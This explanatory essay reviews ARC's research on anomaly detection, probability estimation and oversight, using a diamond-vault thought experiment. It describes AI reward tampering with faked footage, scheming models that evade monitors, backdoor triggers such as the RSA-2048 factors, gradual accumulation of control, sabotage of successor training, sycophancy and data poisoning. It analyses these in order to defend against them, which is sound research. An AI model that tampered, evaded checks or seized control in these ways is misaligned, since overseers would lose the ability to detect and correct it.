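The photograph gets more reward than honest guarding, and so spreads, only while the rate is below about 37 percent. Above that, the photographs die out. A modest improvement in oversight could therefore decide whether the loop converges on honest behaviour, though a form of tampering that got more reward would require a higher rate.

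The detector can't contribute to this rate if it accepts photographs as normal. Christiano's ε test might help at first, because the 300 approved episodes in the error budget are below the earlier example's limit of 500 in a million. But if these episodes increased as fast as the photographs, there would be about 475 after one round and 750 after two, so the test would stop working by the second round.

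Random audits offer a better chance of recovery. If auditors examined 10,000 randomly chosen episodes, about as many as the flags in the error budget, they would have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one of the 300. One correct verdict, with a good explanation, could then be enough for developers to find every other episode that used the same mechanism, correct all the rewards together, and remove the mechanism from the list of normal ones. This is the strongest reason to combine the methods, because careful judges can examine only a few episodes and an explanation could extend their verdicts to the rest. The audits work only if the auditors recognise what the original judges missed. If they also accept the photograph, examining all million episodes would not help.

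A stronger model could find errors in old rewards that its predecessor missed. But if companies use each generation of models to judge the next, a judge that has learned to accept photographs will reward its successor for them. A dishonest judge might do so deliberately. Winer's list of catastrophic failures includes a model that sabotages the training of a newer one, which then attempts a coup. ARC hopes to give automated researchers the same techniques it would give human ones, but it does not claim that aligning one model guarantees the alignment of the systems that model builds.

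Little of the loop's work would carry over automatically to a new network, which would need its own explanation, recorded during its own training. Developers could reuse the nights they had already verified if the model only predicts footage. But if it is a guard that acts, the old inspections show only that its predecessor behaved well, so someone would have to open the vault again.

No experiment has yet tested whether the errors shrink over several rounds. Researchers could start with problems that have known answers, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues did in 2026 when they trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. They would keep the answers out of the loop, run every step for several rounds, and use the answers only to count the harmful episodes that remained. In each round they would measure how many bad episodes the judge approved, how much more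 reward those episodes earned than honest ones, and how often the investigators repeated the judge's mistakes. If the judge and the investigators each miss 10 percent of bad episodes, only 1 percent get past both when their mistakes are independent, but 10 percent do when they miss the same episodes.

The experiment would also have to include tampering that the judge had approved, since a detector's score on unfamiliar backdoors doesn't measure how well it detects harm it has learned to treat as normal. The number of flags would be a poor measure of progress, because it would fall whether the model stopped tampering or switched to a form of tampering already in the reference set.

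## Failures that neither half covers

Suppose the experiment succeeds. The judge stops approving photographs, the investigators rarely excuse one, and the detector flags any output that a new mechanism produced. Oversight and detection then both work as specified, but the vault could still lose its diamond. The alarm could also go off while the diamond is still there, a failure that ARC's own researchers have argued about.

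### A defence nobody has seen before

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi imagines a robber who attacks with a swarm of nanobots, which never appeared in the reference set. The swarm grabs the diamond, but the guard builds its own swarm and shoots the robber's down, and the diamond falls back into place without leaving the vault. The owner has lost nothing, but it is unclear whether the diamond stayed in the vault for the usual reason. Matolcsi doubts that any definition would count faked footage as abnormal and a nanobot battle based on unfamiliar physics as normal.

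Christiano described this problem in his 2022 post for ARC. A detector that can tell tampering from a clever defence may also be able to tell a clever defence from a night when nothing happens, and may therefore treat the defence as suspiciously as it treats tampering.

The flag goes to the overseers, who have to decide whether the battle was a defence or cover for a theft. This is hard because the physics is new to them and any argument about it may be too long to check. If they reject the plan, they lose the diamond. If they get used to approving plans they can't follow, a dishonest guard can get a theft approved by making the plan exotic enough.

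Researchers disagree about how often this would happen. Matolcsi expects constant false alarms, whenever a robber brings a somewhat different drill. Others at ARC expected an honest AI to set off the detector only in much more outlandish situations. Matolcsi isn't sure the disagreement is meaningful, because nobody has an algorithm whose false alarms they could count. An ARC researcher who replied to him listed false alarms among the objections that worried them most, but said Christiano still thought ARC could overcome them.

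Developers could try to collect a more varied reference set, with drills, tunnels and perhaps nanobots. But Matolcsi suspects that any set diverse enough would also contain some misbehaviour by the AI. Unusual nights are also harder to inspect than ordinary ones.

ARC's best reply is the test with a camera and a pressure plate, in which the developers look for the usual common cause of the two readings. They search for a partial explanation that accounts for nearly all of the agreement between the sensors on the reference nights and for each reading separately on the new night. Among the explanations that qualify, they pick the one that explains the least of the sensors' agreement on the new night.

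On the nanobot night, the first condition requires the explanation to include the fact that a safe diamond produces both readings, and the second requires it to include the fact that the guard's swarm kept the diamond safe. Together, these facts explain why the sensors agree, so the detector doesn't flag the night. When a robber fakes both readings, the explanation can include his tampering with the camera and his tampering with the plate but leave out the fact that they occur together. It then explains each reading but not why they agree, so the detector flags the night.

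This would solve the nanobot problem if explanations really can be separated into parts so cleanly, but the test remains on hold, along with the rest of ARC's work on anomaly detection.

### Harm done by somebody else

Instead of holding up the photograph itself, a guard can hire a crew, or build a second AI, and ask for a diamond on the screen. The explanation of the guard's success then depends on another agent's behavior, and may go no further than "the crew is competent and this is its job". Matolcsi worried about this kind of inference because the description fits a crew of forgers as well as a crew of honest guards.

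Oversight may not help, because a judge who reads the contract sees a reasonable fee for a security service, and the critic may know no more about the crew than the judge does.

Christiano wants the explanation to include facts about the AI's surroundings, such as that typing an expression into a calculator gives an accurate result. ARC would learn these facts from data, choosing them for how well they predict, and would aim to learn at least as much about the surroundings as the AI could have. "Paying this crew keeps a diamond on the screen" would predict very well. If the guard also knows that the crew uses photographs, the explanation should include that too, and an estimator could use it.

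That is a sensible standard for a guard that plans the deception, but it offers little protection against one that has only learned that hiring crews is rewarded and does not know what the crews do. Training could even encourage this ignorance if developers penalised only guards that knew what the crews did.

The problem is harder when the guard builds another AI, as Christiano conceded in his 2026 reply to Matolcsi. Neither the developers nor the AI that built the new system would know whether it was aligned. An aligned AI might fail to align its successor just as it might fail at any other difficult task. ARC therefore makes no promise about later systems and offers only a way to align those built in the current paradigm.

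This is a fair limit on what one research programme should claim, but it could matter soon. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, cites OpenAI's prediction that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. His own forecast ranges from several months to several years. Patel describes the hope that AI systems will themselves work out how to control a superintelligence during this acceleration.

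Christiano has also described how that hope could fail. The systems' conceptual research may remain "slop" that training has optimised for short-term performance, and people may struggle to understand AI solutions in new fields quickly enough to trust them. Delegating alignment research would then bring back the problem of the wrong reward, in work where a mistake could affect every later system.

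Developers could require anything the guard builds to go through the same monitored training as the guard did. That would cover a successor trained inside the company, but not people, or an AI that the guard rents from someone else.

### Harm that leaves nothing to find

Christiano and colleagues warned in 2021 that some futures look great on camera but are catastrophically bad. The usual remedies work only if the harm could be discovered by an auditor, by an inspector who opens the vault a month later, or by the hypothetical investigation whose result ARC's estimator would predict. If no investigation would reveal the harm, a bad night at the vault is recorded as a good one.

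Training may push models towards this kind of harm. Christiano describes a model that cheats but wants to avoid penalties. When its developers catch it, they reassert control and retrain it, so the model does better if it can stop them from catching it or from reasserting control. In the vault, a guard that loses reward only for thefts discovered within a month has no reason to avoid one that takes a year to discover.

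The investigator's judgement can also be compromised while the evidence stays intact. An inspector who has come to admire the guard over several years might open an empty vault and believe the diamond is away for cleaning. Johnston and colleagues give sycophancy as an example of a cue that supervisors fail to notice. Models may learn to flatter because flattery sways their raters without the raters noticing.

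Here ARC would need a way to refer to the causes of observations, which Christiano has left for last. After computations, ARC will move to things people can observe and define fairly easily, and then to hidden causes that nobody has defined well. He calls these hidden causes the main philosophically tangled part of the project.

### Harm in acceptable steps

Any investigator could recognize some other kinds of harm, but they build up gradually, so there is no particular day on which to look. Suppose the guard asks to control the lights, then some months later the alarm, then the doors, and then the list of people allowed to inspect the vault. Granting each request makes a robbery less likely, and a judge who hears a good debate about it may be right to say yes. But after three years, nobody can open the vault without the guard's consent.

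Low probability estimation can miss a risk that accumulates over many actions. Suppose the catastrophe detector returns 1 only for an action with more than a 1 percent chance of making the owners lose control permanently. The guard takes 200 actions, each with a 0.5 percent chance. The detector returns 0 every time, and a perfect estimator predicts that it will. But the chance that the owners have lost control by the end is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63 percent.

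An anomaly detector's difficulty comes instead from the choice of reference set. If the developers keep the set from the first year, the guard's new powers will look abnormal, but so will every harmless improvement since then. If they solve the nanobot problem by refreshing the set each month with nights they have approved, they get fewer false alarms, but slow harm becomes harder to detect because each step is compared only with the one before it.

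The natural remedy is to judge whole histories. The scoring function that Winer describes for ARC could score states of the world as well as single outputs, so it could score each state after a request by who could still open the vault. The estimator would then have to predict years ahead, and the situations the guard faced in the third year would depend on what it had changed in the first two. One reader asked Christiano whether ARC's agenda assumes some way to tell which short-term behaviour leads to long-term catastrophe. For harm of this kind, the agenda has to assume such a method, and ARC does not have one yet.

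If a model keeps learning after deployment, an explanation recorded during its original training would soon be out of date, so the monitor would have to run for as long as the guard was in use. The safety case for debate relies on such learning, because it has developers retrain the model every few decisions.

For now, a simpler precaution seems more useful than either. If the guard's permissions expire every month and people have to grant them again from scratch, control can't build up unnoticed. This doesn't depend on a theory of explanation, but people have to keep doing it even after three uneventful years.

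### Training against the explainer

When developers train a model to lower an estimate, they also search for models that the estimator gets wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one version of the guard in 10,000 has a dangerous mechanism that the estimator misses. Its estimate of the catastrophe rate is one in a trillion for these versions and, correctly, about one in a million for all the others. A version chosen at random will almost certainly lack the mechanism. But if the developers compare 50,000 versions and keep the one with the lowest estimate, they have an over 99 percent chance of picking one that has it.

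This is an instance of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. Matolcsi therefore argues that an estimate would have to be extremely reliable before anyone trained against it. Simpler detectors, such as classifiers that read a model's internal activity, can become much less accurate when researchers train models to evade them.

In 2026 a reader asked Christiano why a model that had learned to game behavioural tests would not also game the explainer. He answered that a loss based on behaviour can't distinguish a schemer from an honest model if both act the same way in training, and can't depend on what either would do elsewhere. But a loss based on mechanisms can take into account how the model is thinking, so it can penalise a way of thinking that would lead to bad behaviour outside the training distribution. ARC would still test its algorithms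 on paper against a model trying to get a low loss in order to take over later.

Winer's account of what makes an estimate mechanistic supports this answer. Its rule against generalising from samples covers every component of the model and any complicated object built from those components. Winer also wants to break the model into simple pieces that can't coordinate with one another. Deception would lie in how neurons interact, so checking them one by one isn't enough.

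Christiano's answer deals well with whether the information needed to catch a schemer exists. A schemer that looks perfect from outside must still contain its plan, and an explainer that finds the plan can penalise it. But he assumes that the explainer has no exploitable errors, which is what the reader was asking about. ARC hopes to prove or argue that its algorithms have none, though it has no complete algorithm to test.

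Matolcsi doubts that estimates for large models could ever be so reliable. He asks readers to imagine giving ChatGPT ten random words from the dictionary and estimating how often it would write at least 100 words that end in a threat to kill the user. A story can reach that ending in a vast number of unlikely ways, and he sees no way to add them up. ARC's usual response was that an estimate needs to be only as good as the model's own knowledge, but Matolcsi never worked out exactly what this meant. If it meant the probability that a scheming model privately assigns to a coup, then finding it would be the old problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

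Some schemes would defeat the training without fooling the estimator. In an old example of Christiano's, an AI behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. The AI can check the factors by multiplying them, but the developers can't put them into a test because they don't know them, and a random guess at one of them has less than one chance in 10^300 of being right. An estimator could estimate a risk that small quite accurately, but the risk would be far too small to influence training. The AI would still misbehave once someone factored the number and it saw the factors.

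When Matolcsi wrote about this in 2025, ARC acknowledged the problem and, as far as he knew, had no solution. An anomaly detector might do better, because a check that had always failed would suddenly succeed, as in Xu's example of the model that waits for day 50. But the detector would have to catch the change the first time it happened, and before the AI had done anything irreversible.

### Whose judgement, and about what

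All of these methods need something to align a model to, which Winer calls the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. He describes the best current plans as a mix of corrigibility, where the AI defers to what its user will say later, and indirect normativity, where it defers to its own guess about what an idealised version of the user would say.

Suppose the diamond's owner is in debt and tells the guard to let a dealer take the stone tonight for a tenth of its value. A guard that defers to her future self might keep the stone overnight and ask her again in the morning. A guard that defers to an idealised version of her might decide that she would refuse the sale if she were calmer and better informed, and lock the dealer out whatever she says in the morning.

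The future owner is a real person, so she will eventually give an answer that can correct the guard's prediction. But the guard has all night to influence her. It can't influence an idealised owner, because she doesn't exist, but nobody can ask her whether the guard guessed right either. Winer's preferred version, which leaves the hard questions to the user's later judgement, is meant to stay close to the real person.

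He suspects that ARC's tools could train a model towards either target if they worked at all. Nobody at ARC has worked out how, and he doesn't expect to be able to test an answer for years. Progress would require someone who understood both ARC's methods and the wider field. He thinks few people do, and he hopes to become one of them.

A reader of Christiano's 2026 announcement objected that explanations can't supply what is missing here, because alignment is a relation between a model, the people it serves, their intentions and the situation. For example, judging whether an employee did what a manager wanted requires knowing the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken, and whether the employee could have asked. A model's weights determine what it computes, but not which differences in that computation matter.

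For example, a man might arrive at the vault with the owner's signed permission to take the diamond. An explanation might show that the guard distinguishes a signature given at gunpoint from one given because of debt, and even where in the network it does so. But the explanation, however detailed, would not show the developers whether they ought to treat the two signatures differently.

This is a convincing argument that explanations alone will not produce an aligned model, but ARC doesn't claim that they will, and Winer lists the target as a separate ingredient. It is a weaker objection to the narrower aim of preventing catastrophes. The same reader accepted that explanations could give strong assurance about limited properties, such as whether a system took an irreversible step without confirmation. Recognizing the release of a deadly virus as a catastrophe doesn't take much interpretation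 either. But a model can stay within every such limit and still serve its user badly. Judging whether a model is slowly accumulating control takes more interpretation than recognizing a virus release, but less than judging whether it serves its user well.

Another reader, commenting on ARC's 2024 overview, pointed to a regress. To say that a model generalises correctly, developers have to learn how people want it to generalise. That requires a model of people, and people also have preferences about how others model them.

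### Inputs that somebody has optimised

In Winer's pipeline, developers distrust the model but largely trust the data, because natural data hasn't been optimised to fool anyone. In his simplest case, the input is drawn from a bell curve with a known width and an unknown centre. The developers estimate the centre from samples, then use the model's weights to calculate its average behaviour over the whole curve. This is more accurate than running the model on each sample, but the result can only be as good as the fitted curve.

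Matolcsi gives an example of how much can depend on the inputs. Suppose an AI behaves catastrophically if a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, all three will occur together in about eight of every trillion prompts. But unkind prompts may well be untrue more often than others. This correlation is a fact about the world, so analyzing the AI's weights will reveal it only if the AI has learned it. ARC's position was that nobody could hope to do better than this.

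That is reasonable when the correlation is an accident. But suppose someone who knows about the trigger deliberately adds prompts with all three properties, at a rate of one in 100,000. A sample of 10,000 prompts has about a 90 percent chance of containing none of them. The developers would then report a rate of eight in a trillion, when the true rate was more than a million times higher.

Winer makes an exception for data poisoning, but the exception could become very large. A guard that reads emails, web pages and messages from other AI systems will receive more and more text written by models trained to please or persuade their readers. That text may not be malicious, but its source has still been optimised.

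One possible reply is to explain the writer as well. If the inputs come from a neural network with known weights, developers can analyse the writer and the guard as a single computation. An outside researcher suggested something similar to Matolcsi for artificial test inputs, and argued that it would take little extra work. Matolcsi agreed about the work but answered that this moves the problem to the writer, which itself learned from real data. The approach also requires the writer's weights, which a company would have for its own models but not for a stranger's.

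Inputs written by a model also weaken Christiano's argument that "the model always behaves nicely" is too complicated to accept as a fact about the data. The argument seems right for data from nature, but a company might well use an older copy of the guard to write its test nights, or to throw out the ones that look unrealistic. That copy already contains most of what makes the fact complicated. If it discarded the nights on which the guard would steal the diamond, only nights of good behaviour would remain, and an explanation that preferred simpler facts would miss the reason the guard looked honest.
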